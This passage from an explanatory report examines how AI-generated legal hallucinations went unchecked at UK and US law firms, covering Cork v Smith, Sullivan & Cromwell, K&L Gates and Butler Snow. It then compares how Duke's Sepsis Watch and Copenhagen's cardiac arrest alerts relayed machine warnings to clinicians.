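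The best opportunity came on the afternoon of 30 March, after Poulton's approval and before the letter went out. Lawyer A was unsure enough about the quotation to ask the tool about it again, but did not ask either supervisor whether to change the wording, though both had sent messages within the previous hour and a half. The tool gave sensible advice but could not hold back the letter, so asking it did not surface the doubt in the sense used here. The judge thought that if Lawyer A had told the supervisors why the quotation marks had gone, the letter would probably not have gone out in that form.

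Lawyer A's reasons for staying silent are unknown. Speaking up would have meant reopening a letter that a partner had already approved, and probably admitting to having used AI without saying so. That would deter many junior employees, but there is no evidence that it deterred Lawyer A.

On 14 April, Lawyer A could have forwarded the tool's statement that the words appeared nowhere in the rule. Poulton asked the right question that day, but she also suggested an answer, so Lawyer A only had to agree. If Poulton had instead asked to see the page where Lawyer A had found the rule, agreeing would not have been enough.

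Poulton could also have gone to Cottee, and she accepts that she should have. She told the court she had been confused about why the draft mentioned paragraph 5 at all. By then, a judge had accused the firm in writing of quoting a rule that did not exist, and the partner responsible for the matter apparently didn't know.

### Why the court's queries did not bring a full check

The query of 20 March was about a legal power and did not suggest that anyone had made a mistake. Lawyer A had used the firm's standard documents and found nothing missing from them, and so seems to have put the query down to an oversight by the court. A question like that seems settled once someone has an answer, and the false rule looked like a complete answer.

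The approvals on 30 March then made the letter seem more credible than it was. Poulton and Cottee both reviewed it, but neither checked the one sentence on which it depended. Poulton relied on Cottee's review, and Cottee relied on the text that the associates had given him. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, although the judge doesn't use the term.

The second query is harder to explain away, because it stated plainly that the words did not exist. The judge thought it should have alerted Poulton that Lawyer A might have used AI. Poulton said she was trying so urgently to find a solution that she fixated on explaining what she assumed Lawyer A had done. She did not stop to talk to Lawyer A about what had really happened.

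It is unclear how much of this was due to workload, and the judgment gives no figures for the lawyers' hours or caseloads. The judge had "no doubt" that Lawyer A was working under pressure, and he assumed that the two senior lawyers were also under considerable pressure at times. He held that this excused none of them from checking.

Time pressure explains little about the first letter. Ten days passed between the court's query and the reply, although Lawyer A was on holiday for part of that time. On 30 March, Lawyer A spent about 15 minutes discussing the quotation with the tool, longer than it would have taken to look up the rule. Pressure probably mattered more for the second letter, which the firm drafted on the day the query arrived. But neither of the court's emails, as the judgment quotes them, set a deadline, and the firm could have replied briefly that it was looking into the matter.

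### What the judge decided

The judge had to conclude that both letters were misleading, as Poulton and Cottee accepted. He was satisfied that neither had meant to mislead the court, but he thought both should have checked the quotation. He also thought that the supervision of Lawyer A appeared to have been inadequate, and that someone should have told Lawyer A, if nobody had, to check the references the tool gave and to tell their supervisors about any use of AI.

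He was more cautious about Lawyer A's honesty. He called their conduct "very troubling" and wrote that some of the later chats might look like an attempt to create a cover story. On balance, he thought the letters may well have come from a serious lack of care and judgment. Lawyer A may not have realised that the tool had invented the text, and may have been trying to find out how it had reached its conclusion. The judge decided that contempt of court proceedings would be disproportionate.

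He also left some questions to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. These include whether Lawyer A checked any of the references, why they produced a misleading explanation, and whether they believed what the two letters said.

Pinsent Masons had already referred itself to the SRA. The judge treated that referral and a published judgment admonishing the firm, Cottee and Poulton as an appropriate response. The firm agreed to pay the extra costs of its former clients, who had moved to new solicitors and obtained most of what they wanted on 8 May. The firm said in a statement that it had apologised to the court and was strengthening its processes and oversight (Szaniszlo, *Pinsent Masons slammed by judge over junior lawyer’s AI blunder*, Legal Cheek).

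The admonishment named the two supervisors but not Lawyer A. The firm had withheld the name because Lawyer A was junior, because it had duties as their employer and because the senior lawyers had played a part. The judge acknowledged that a public rebuke has "little teeth" when nobody knows whom it is aimed at. But he would have had to hear from Lawyer A before naming them, and he didn't want to spend more court time on it. After the hearing, Lawyer A identified themselves to the regulator, the SRA.

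The judge added that if the firm had given the true reason and a proper apology in April, he might have done no more than make sure it paid its clients' costs. A frank conversation with Lawyer A before the second letter went out would probably have spared all three lawyers much of what followed.

### The junior or the supervisors?

The case for blaming Lawyer A is that they alone knew where the text came from and had read the warnings. Poulton and Cottee could reasonably expect a qualified solicitor to quote a rule only after finding it in a reliable source. Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech’s Fault?* quotes people who see such failures as ordinary bad work. Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, says lawyers learn to check their sources, and Maurice Allen, a legal recruiter who used to practise at large firms, calls such checking basic quality control. In the New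 Law Journal, Elisabeth Mason of the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper also sees a failure of human judgement more than of technology, but she links the failure to how firms will train juniors once AI does much of the routine work.

Maria Ward-Brennan argues the opposite in her column for the newspaper City AM, *Pinsent Masons is not the only City law firm*. She thinks the junior has taken most of the blame and that it should pass to the senior associate and the partner, since the client instructed the partner and was paying for his judgement as well as the junior's time. The supervisors also had more authority. Either could have stopped the letter, and they didn't need to know anything about AI to look up a rule.

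The law supports part of each view. The judge relied on *Ayinde*, a 2025 High Court ruling, under which both the lawyer who does AI research and anyone who relies on it have a duty to check it. Supervisors also remain accountable for the work they supervise, so blaming Lawyer A doesn't clear Poulton and Cottee. Both admitted that they should have checked, though Cottee also attributed the episode to the associates' "over enthusiastic use" of a new tool.

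Edward Levey KC, a barrister who specialises in professional negligence, told the Law Gazette that AI can make juniors more confident, so they ask for less help, and can make their work look more expert, so seniors check it less. The second effect fits Poulton's belief that Lawyer A had found a rule she had missed. The first fits less well, because Lawyer A repeatedly asked the tool about the quotation and does not seem very confident. The tool may have let Lawyer A raise a doubt without admitting it to a colleague. That would be a worse problem for escalation than overconfidence, because the junior would have a doubt and the people with authority would never hear of it.

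Luke Tucker Harrison, managing partner of the London firm Keidan Harrison, told the same paper that his firm bars AI from documents meant for a court, even for first drafts, and requires juniors to tell supervisors and clients whenever they use it. The ban would have covered the two letters. If Lawyer A had disclosed using AI, Poulton and Cottee would at least have known to check the quotation, provided they knew what could go wrong. But disclosure depends on the junior being open about using the tool, and Lawyer A was not.

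The firm may also share some of the blame. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) calls the case an unfortunate one of delegation, with the work ending up with an AI system. Richard Dawson, who advises law firms on AI, complained to the Law Gazette about AI policies that sit unread in inboxes and juniors who turn to unmonitored tools to meet their targets. His second complaint doesn't apply here, since Lawyer A used the firm's own pilot tool, which kept a full record of the chats. The first might apply, but the judgment doesn't establish what training Lawyer A had, and the judge left that question to the SRA.

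Courts do sometimes hold the firm primarily responsible. RPC's *Regulatory Pulse* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a firm had cited fictitious authorities that AI software had generated. The judge made no referral to the SRA because he blamed the firm's management more than the individual solicitor.

### What the regulator has done since

Soon after the judgment, the SRA told the Law Gazette that it was considering the matter. By early October 2026, it had announced no decision about Pinsent Masons or any of the three lawyers.

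The SRA has, however, paid more attention to such cases in general. According to the Law Gazette, it received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. In August, it published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse* says the notice cites Cork v Smith among other cases. City AM's *Watchdog takes aim at lawyers blaming juniors for AI blunders* interprets the notice as a rebuke to senior lawyers who blame their juniors, because it reminds supervisors that they remain accountable. The SRA declined to comment.

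A later case suggests that the second letter could matter more to the outcome than the first. According to Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal*, the tribunal struck off a solicitor named Kumar, who had cited non-existent authorities in his own defence. When the SRA pointed out the errors, he used AI to write the correction, which contained more false material. The tribunal gave very substantial weight to his repeating the misconduct after the errors had been explained to him. Kumar also had a criminal conviction and was answering only for his own work, so his punishment is a weak guide to what the three Pinsent Masons lawyers can expect.

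## American law firms whose checks did not catch AI errors

In Cork v Smith, a junior lawyer passed false text to two supervisors, who did not check it. In two American cases from 2025, colleagues trusted false citations partly because they came from a partner. In a third case, from April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed a document containing AI errors despite compulsory training and a separate review of its citations. None of the firms caught its own errors before an opponent or the court did.

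### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell represents the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings in a New York bankruptcy court. On 9 April 2026, it filed an emergency motion, in part to obtain orders without advance notice to the other side. In a letter to Chief Judge Martin Glenn on 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, who co-chairs the firm's restructuring practice and signed the letter, had learned of the errors on the evening of 16 April, seven days after the filing and two days before he told the judge. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) puts the time from filing to letter at ten days, but the dates in the letter give nine.

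Sullivan & Cromwell learned of the errors from the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Dietderich phoned Boies Schiller Flexner on the Friday to thank it and apologise.

Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked whether they had done so. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. Dietderich admitted that these rules were not followed when the motion was prepared.

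The firm also has a procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone has used AI. That review missed the hallucinations, along with other mistakes that Dietderich attributed at least partly to manual error. So the difficulty of spotting AI errors was probably not the only reason the review failed. A reviewer who opened each cited case and compared it with the motion should have found both kinds of error. Dietderich did not explain who had used the tool, who had done the review, or whether the emergency had cut the review short.

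Press counts of the errors differ, partly because they can be counted in several ways. The schedule attached to the letter has 42 entries, 21 for the emergency motion and 21 for five other filings in the case. Some entries correct several mistakes, so the number of individual mistakes is higher. Many of the mistakes are wrong page numbers, but one entry removes a supposed Bankruptcy Code quotation that supported the request to act without notice.

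The firm believes that AI caused errors only in the motion, but the schedule does not separate those from the manual errors, so the number of AI errors is unknown. The mistakes that the firm does not attribute to AI include wrong subtitles for two human rights reports, and the firm gives no reason in the letter for ruling out AI in those cases. It is also unclear whether Judge Glenn has taken any action against the firm.

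### Research that passed from one firm to another

The case of K&L Gates and Ellis George shows how people can lose track of the fact that research came from AI before it reaches a court. The two firms jointly represented Jackie Lacey in her suit against the insurer State Farm. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as a special master to handle a dispute over documents. Wilner describes what happened in an order filed in that court (2025).

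Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial in a different case, due to start on 14 April 2025. To save time, he used Google's Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers to research an outline for a brief in Lacey's case. On 9 April, he emailed the outline to Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, and Keian Vahedy, an associate there. He did not mention that he had used AI, and they did not ask where the citations came from.

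Vahedy wrote the draft. He checked the cases he had found but not those in the outline, which he believed Copeland had checked. He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Keech made general comments and assumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland, whose firm was to finalise and file the brief, assumed that the people drafting it had checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

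This is a clear example of diffusion of responsibility. Each of the three lawyers could point to someone else who seemed better placed to check, and none asked whether that person had. The deadline does not fully explain the failure, because the outline arrived five days before the brief was due.

K&L Gates had tried to prevent this kind of error by blocking its lawyers from AI tools until they had completed training on them. Keech and Vahedy had no access and used no AI on the brief. But the block did not cover research that arrived by email from a trusted colleague at another firm. If Copeland had added a line saying that some of the citations came from AI, Vahedy would have had a reason to check them.

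### What happened after the first query

Wilner received the brief at about noon on 14 April. He thought the citations were persuasive enough to look up, but he could not find one of the cases or a long quotation from another. Shortly after 4pm, he emailed the lawyers and asked them to check both.

They replied within about two hours. Copeland supplied replacements for the two items and filed a corrected brief. Vahedy confirmed the replacements and emailed Wilner that the errors had been "inadvertently included" and that the lawyers had dealt with them. About half a dozen other AI errors remained. Keech later said he had realised something was wrong with the citation check, but thought the problem was probably limited to the two items and caused by trouble uploading the document.

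Wilner was not satisfied, and the next day he ordered the lawyers to explain under oath how the errors had got in, who was responsible and whether anyone had used AI. He also ordered Copeland or Keech to check every citation personally. By 18 April, both partners and Vahedy had done a full check, and Copeland had admitted using AI.

The lawyers fixed only the two citations named in the first query. The second query listed who had to do the work and set a three-day deadline for checking everything. It also included a threat of sanctions, so the wording alone may not explain the better answer. Even so, a manager who finds one false citation should probably ask for a check of the whole document.

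Wilner concluded that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith", and he thought the corrected brief was perhaps the worst part. He refused to consider Lacey's briefs on the issue and denied her the documents she wanted. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 covering his own fees and $5,000 going towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not penalize any individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies and saw the affair as "a collective debacle".

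K&L Gates argued that it should not be sanctioned because it had strict AI rules, had not known that AI was used, and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Wilner still held both firms liable. Lacey was not at fault and did not have to pay any of the money, but she lost the motion.

### Butler Snow's lawyers and Butler Snow

Judge Anna Manasco divided the blame differently in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a sanctions order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prison system against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. According to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025), the firm had received more than $40 million from its client since 2020.

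William Cranford drafted two routine motions in May 2025 and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and five were false. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing, then signed and filed the motions. He did not usually check citations that his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second for a few minutes and relied on Reeves's review.

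The group had an understanding that whoever added a citation was responsible for its accuracy, but nobody else checked whether Reeves had verified his. Cranford told the judge he understood his signature to mean that he had verified the motions, so he knew he was formally responsible, but this did not change his habit. That fits Liu and Wu's result for the doctors in the full-responsibility group, although Cranford was describing his understanding after the event.

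Johnson's lawyers pointed out the false citations on 15 May. Manasco searched for the cases herself and found none. In July, she publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to every lawyer at the firm, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. The case stopped for 30 days so the state could hire other lawyers (Route Fifty, *Federal judge removes attorneys from Alabama DOC lawsuit after AI fabricated citations*, 2025).

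Butler Snow itself was not sanctioned, in large part because of its AI policies. In June 2023, it had emailed all its lawyers a warning that AI output could look well researched and be entirely wrong. The email also required them to get written permission from a practice group leader before using AI for research, and to check any results by traditional methods. Manasco found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. The policies counted against Reeves, because he had received the warnings and ignored them.

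Butler Snow also reviewed the filings the five lawyers had made since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. It paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the review. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabricated ones.

The firm may also have benefited because Rule 11, the usual federal rule on false court papers, does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, which these were. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, so good policies might not have been enough to protect the firm. Manasco instead had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something close to it, and she judged the firm on its own conduct.

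The policies also had a gap that let the error through. Butler Snow told the judge that it needed to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify whatever they sign, even when a senior colleague sends it. It promised a new procedure in which someone confirms before filing that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. That check would apply whether or not Reeves had disclosed using ChatGPT.

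### What the American Bar Association asks of supervisors

The American Bar Association (ABA) had addressed these duties in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on how staff may use AI. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and other staff under them meet their professional duties when using AI, and the firm should train those staff and lawyers. Lawyers must also check AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules, so it can guide state regulators and courts but does not bind them.

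Sullivan & Cromwell and Butler Snow both had written policies and had warned their lawyers about hallucinations. Those steps do not show whether supervisors made reasonable efforts to see that people followed the policies. Lunsford did not ask anyone to verify the citations in his team's motions, and Manasco treated this as a serious failure in a practice group leader. Tracking who has completed a training module is easier than finding out whether those people open the cases they cite, so a firm could easily have good training records but know little about whether its lawyers check their citations.

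The duty to supervise also fits some errors better than others. It would have applied directly in Cork v Smith, where a junior lawyer produced the false text. But Cranford did not supervise Reeves, and Vahedy, an associate at another firm, did not supervise Copeland. The separate duty to check before filing could have protected the court in those cases, provided that one named person had to check every citation, whatever its source.

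### How the errors surfaced, and what fast disclosure changed

| | Sullivan & Cromwell | Ellis George and K&L Gates | Butler Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed the false material | 9 April 2026 | 14 April 2025 | 7 and 12 May 2025 |
| Who found the errors | Opposing lawyers | Special master | Opposing lawyers |
| First response to the court | Apology and a list of corrections | Corrected brief that still had AI errors | Two lawyers asked to miss the hearing |
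| Admitted the AI errors | 18 April 2026 | 18 April 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Days from filing to admission | 9 | 4 | 12 and 7 |

The people who found these errors looked up the cases, which the firms' own lawyers could also have done. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations, since a false one damages the side that filed it. That protection is weaker when a judge decides without hearing from an opponent. It was also missing in the Lacey case, where both sides filed their briefs at the same time and neither was due to reply.

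Wilner and Manasco both noted that the false citations mostly supported correct points of law. Neither accepted this as an excuse, and Manasco called it "a stroke of pure luck". False citations are harder to catch when the point of law is correct, because a lawyer who knows the subject sees a familiar point and has no reason to doubt the case cited for it. In Cork v Smith, by contrast, the judge became suspicious because the supposed rule surprised him.

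Speed alone does not explain how the courts treated the firms. Ellis George and K&L Gates admitted the AI errors in the fewest days but still had to pay. Their reply within two hours was the fastest of all, but it made matters worse because it suggested that they had fixed the problem. A quick response also counted against Butler Snow's lawyers. Three hours after Manasco demanded an explanation, Lunsford and an associate, Daniel Chism, asked to be excused from the hearing. Manasco saw the request as a sign that Lunsford was not taking the problem seriously, and Lunsford later admitted that he had not yet looked into how far it went.

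Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to the judge two days after Dietderich learned of the errors, and by then it had rechecked every filing in the case. The letter listed all the errors and gave a cause, and the firm filed a corrected motion the same day. The outcome is unclear, so the case is not evidence that these steps led to leniency.

Wilner cites two earlier rulings that give some support to the idea that candour helps. In *United States v. Cohen*, a lawyer told the court that she could not verify citations in a colleague's brief, and the judge did not find bad faith. In *United States v. Hayes*, the judge sanctioned a lawyer who had given a misleading answer about where his citations came from. The lawyers' conduct may have differed in other ways, so these rulings are weak evidence about how much disclosure matters.

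Admitting an error does not always protect lawyers from punishment. Butler Snow's lawyers admitted the whole problem three days after the judge's order, but she still removed three of them from the case. She thought the reprimands and modest fines common in earlier cases had failed to deter others. In another Alabama case, Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani voluntarily paid more than $55,000 in legal fees after filing hallucinated cases. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that the judge reprimanded the lawyer but did not sanction the firm.

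Wilner fined the firms and spared the individuals, while Manasco did the reverse, so a lawyer who discovers a false citation has little idea what will happen if they admit it. A firm that wants to learn of such errors early may therefore need to say in advance how it will treat someone who reports one.

Early disclosure has a more certain benefit for the court, because it leaves less time for a judge to rely on a false citation. Wilner wrote that he had nearly relied on the false cases in an order of his own.

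### How many such errors there are

These firms are part of a much larger group. In July 2025, EDRM, an organisation for lawyers and others who handle electronic evidence, reported at least 144 cases in the United States and 234 worldwide. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* refers to hundreds of decisions that touch on the issue.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a widely used public database of such cases. It records only errors that a tribunal addressed in a decision, so it leaves out false citations that a firm caught before filing, that lawyers corrected without a ruling, or that nobody noticed. A letter like Sullivan & Cromwell's would not qualify unless the judge addressed the errors in a decision.

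The database can show that the problem is widespread, but not how often firms' checks fail. A rising count is also hard to interpret, because lawyers could be using AI more or checking it less, or judges could be looking up more citations. Wilner's case might never have been counted if he had not wanted to read the decisions cited in the brief.

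## Clinical alerts with and without a person to pass them on

In the court cases, doubts about AI output reached the people in charge too late or not at all. Hospital alert systems tend to have the opposite problem. They produce many warnings, some false, and busy staff learn to ignore them. Two systems from autumn 2018 handled this in different ways. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a nurse looked into each serious sepsis warning and phoned the emergency doctor. In Copenhagen, cardiac arrest warnings appeared directly on the screen of the person taking the emergency call.

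Doctors at Duke said a nurse's call got their attention better than a pop-up alert. Call handlers in Copenhagen did not do measurably better with alerts than without them. This suggests that having a person pass on alerts helps, but the two systems differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

### From the model to the bedside

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke built its system, Sepsis Watch, and started using it on 5 November 2018. Duke's earlier automatic alerts had not improved patients' outcomes and had caused alarm fatigue, in which staff get so many alarms that they stop responding. The designers concluded that these frontline staff might be the wrong people to receive the new alerts.

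Every hour, a deep learning model estimates how likely each adult in the emergency department is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and medical history. A separate set of rules checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the hospital's definition of sepsis. A tablet app shows each patient as a coloured card: black for those who meet the definition, red for high risk, orange for medium and yellow for low.

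One rapid response nurse per shift watches the tablet while still helping with deteriorating patients all over the hospital. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient. The attending reviews the case and decides whether to treat for sepsis, and the patient goes on the app's treatment list only if the attending agrees. Emergency department staff carry out all the tests and treatment. The nurse then tracks whether they complete the standard steps on time, such as giving antibiotics within three hours, and follows up if something is missing.

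A committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders governed the tool. It received weekly figures on alerts and treatment times, and had to approve every change. At first, if a doctor had ordered treatment but nobody had given it yet, the rapid response nurse called a charge nurse who managed patient intake, and the charge nurse was supposed to tell the patient's nurse. The committee approved an early change that let the rapid response nurse call the patient's nurse directly, which removed a step where the message could get lost. Duke also began using a field in the patient record that named the doctor covering each patient, so the rapid response nurse knew whom to phone.

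### Persuading the doctors

Duke's developers invited Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", to study the project. She was not a complete outsider, as she also co-authored the paper by Sendak and colleagues. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins argue that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships and that someone has to repair them. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair work.

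The project team had expected some friction, and in the four weeks before the launch it spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the groups involved. But the nurses still had to work out for themselves how to handle the calls. They rarely knew the emergency doctors, and the calls reversed the usual chain of command. One nurse's first reaction to the plan was "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article).

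Doctors also wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient, but it gave no reasons. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, says in WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". So the nurses used the alert as a prompt to study the chart and argue from the patient's condition. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they also used what they knew about the doctors' schedules and gauged the doctors' mood by asking how they were.

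The nurses also grouped patients into a single call. Hao reports that they decided on one call a day, while interviews with the nurses suggest several calls, each covering one area of the department. Either way, grouping patients made the calls less annoying but could delay news about some of them, which matters because early treatment is crucial for this condition.

Because of the chart review, the doctor heard a colleague's clinical concern as well as a risk score. However, the nurse's reasons for concern did not necessarily match the factors behind the score, and staff misunderstood how the model worked. One nurse thought it searched records for keywords. One doctor told co-workers to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians, which could encourage automation bias. The project team changed its training materials after hearing of such misunderstandings.

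### Attention without much trust

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The interviews began four months into the programme to give them time to reflect on it. The nurses thought the model was accurate, but the physicians trusted it less. One complained that a call came an hour after every order for blood cultures, a test for infection, so the model seemed to be repeating the doctor's own suspicion. A physician also described at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

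The calls got doctors to listen, though they do not seem to have persuaded them that the model was reliable. Doctors said that a call got their attention immediately and caused less alarm fatigue than pop-up alerts, which they were more likely to ignore. Even when they did not believe a prediction, they reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. That is a reasonable response to an uncertain warning, and it may be all that the person receiving the warning needs to do.

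Several physicians said they would trust the model more if they heard about cases it had caught and they had missed. The nurses had received data on the programme's success, which may partly explain why they were more positive. Three of the eight nurses had also helped to develop the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians. As with the clinicians' stated reasons for trust discussed earlier, these self-reports may be mistaken.

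### Sepsis Watch since the pilot

The pilot ran until June 2019, and Duke then extended the system to all three of its emergency departments (Malone, 2020, *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*). Hao writes that the system dramatically reduced deaths, but bases this on anecdotes from managers and clinicians. The paper by Sendak and colleagues has no data on outcomes after the launch. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) presents Duke's treatment figures as evidence of improvement, including that 62% of patients received antibiotics on time, but those figures are for patients from before the launch.

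That review also covers a test of the model on data from 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions are accurate elsewhere, but not whether the nurse's call makes a difference.

Duke planned to evaluate the system by comparing results before and after the launch. Because the hospital introduced the calls at the same time as the model, this comparison could not have separated their effects. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, writes that Elish and Watkins wonder whether regular calls about sepsis helped simply by keeping it on doctors' minds. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down and waiting for them to ring.

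There is better evidence on outcomes for another deep learning model for sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compares care in two emergency departments before and after they adopted it. The share of patients who received the full package of sepsis care rose by 5 percentage points, and the share who died of sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported telling the doctor or other provider about the concern in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. This fits the idea that it helps to have a person pass on the alert, but nurses may have spoken up mostly about the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

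### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Nurses and paramedics answer the 130,000 or so emergency calls that Copenhagen's emergency medical service receives each year. If someone's heart has stopped, the call handler has to recognise this from what the caller says, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions. The service tried out a model that transcribed the calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the handler's main screen. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the tool did not explain its predictions.

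*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the alerts that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 of them as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to two groups, one in which the handler saw the alert and one in which the system suppressed it. Handlers who saw an alert could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

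Most of the alerts were false. After removing these and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation, the researchers analysed 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the handler | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
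| Handler began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (p = .15). The timings also suggest that the alerts had little influence. Handlers who saw an alert recognised the cardiac arrest about 20 seconds after it appeared, while those in the other group recognised it about 22 seconds after the suppressed alert would have appeared.

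Blomberg and colleagues conclude that handlers did not comply with the alerts. They think they should have trained the handlers more, and that a sensitive model is not enough if staff lack confidence in it. They also want the model to produce fewer false alerts. They suggest that handlers may have learned from the alerts they saw and then done better on calls without one, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

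False alerts are probably a large part of the explanation. In the group that saw alerts, 2,122 of 2,581 (82%) were false, so handlers had good reason to doubt them. The number of alerts seems a less likely cause, since it comes to about five a day across the whole service. A doubtful alert can still be worth acting on, because missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. By the researchers' figures, obeying every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest caught. That would increase emergency dispatches by 2.7%, which a service might well accept.

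The trial also had less chance of finding a benefit than its size suggests. The researchers planned it to detect a 10-point improvement, but handlers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so that was impossible. The rate was so high because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which were probably easier for people to detect too. Across all 1,110 arrests in the calls the model processed, handlers recognised 77.5% and the model 85.0%. A standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a range for the effect of alerts from about 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

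*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025) still describes such systems as having "clear potential" and cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls. But an analysis of old recordings can only show what the model would have detected, while the trial tested whether handlers would act on its alerts. Blomberg and colleagues advised further thought before using the tool in routine practice.

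### Newer alerts, and what happens to an override

Both systems predate today's language models, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current tools. How staff respond to a warning may have changed less. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed 23 studies published up to February 2025. Of the 18 that gave enough information on implementation, only three described a system in full use. The review found that adoption depended more consistently on fit with clinical work and on clinicians' involvement than on accuracy alone, but it did not grade the quality of the studies.

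Alerts don't always need a person to pass them on. One system in the review detects heart attacks and alerts doctors directly on their smartphones. The time from a patient's arrival to the procedure that reopens the blocked artery fell from 69 to 61 minutes. Perhaps this worked because a doctor can quickly check such an alert against the patient's heart trace, whereas early sepsis is hard to confirm.

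The review gives few details of how hospitals record overrides, where a clinician rejects a tool's advice. One tool for ordering scans had a structured form for documenting overrides. Clinicians changed only 0.1% of all imaging orders in response to its alerts, but many orders would not have triggered an alert, so the override rate can't be calculated from this figure. Another tool had an "emergency medical exception" that let staff bypass its recommendations.

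Saleem and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep a documented right to override the tool, check its performance on their own patients at set intervals and record who is accountable for it. Their practical reason is that one hospital admission tool became less accurate after launch, with one of its scores falling from 0.91 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only three of 20 studies reported any provision for updating the model. A rise in overrides could give early warning of such a decline if someone reads the records.

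For that purpose, the record should include the reason for dismissing an alert. Copenhagen's database stored the time of every alert, heeded or ignored, but the handler might have considered and rejected an ignored alert or never looked at it. Duke's app kept dismissed patients visible on a separate list, and from January 2019 nurses could add a comment of up to 200 characters about any patient. The nurse wrote a formal note in the medical record only for patients who were to be treated for sepsis, so the reasons for a dismissal probably got less attention.

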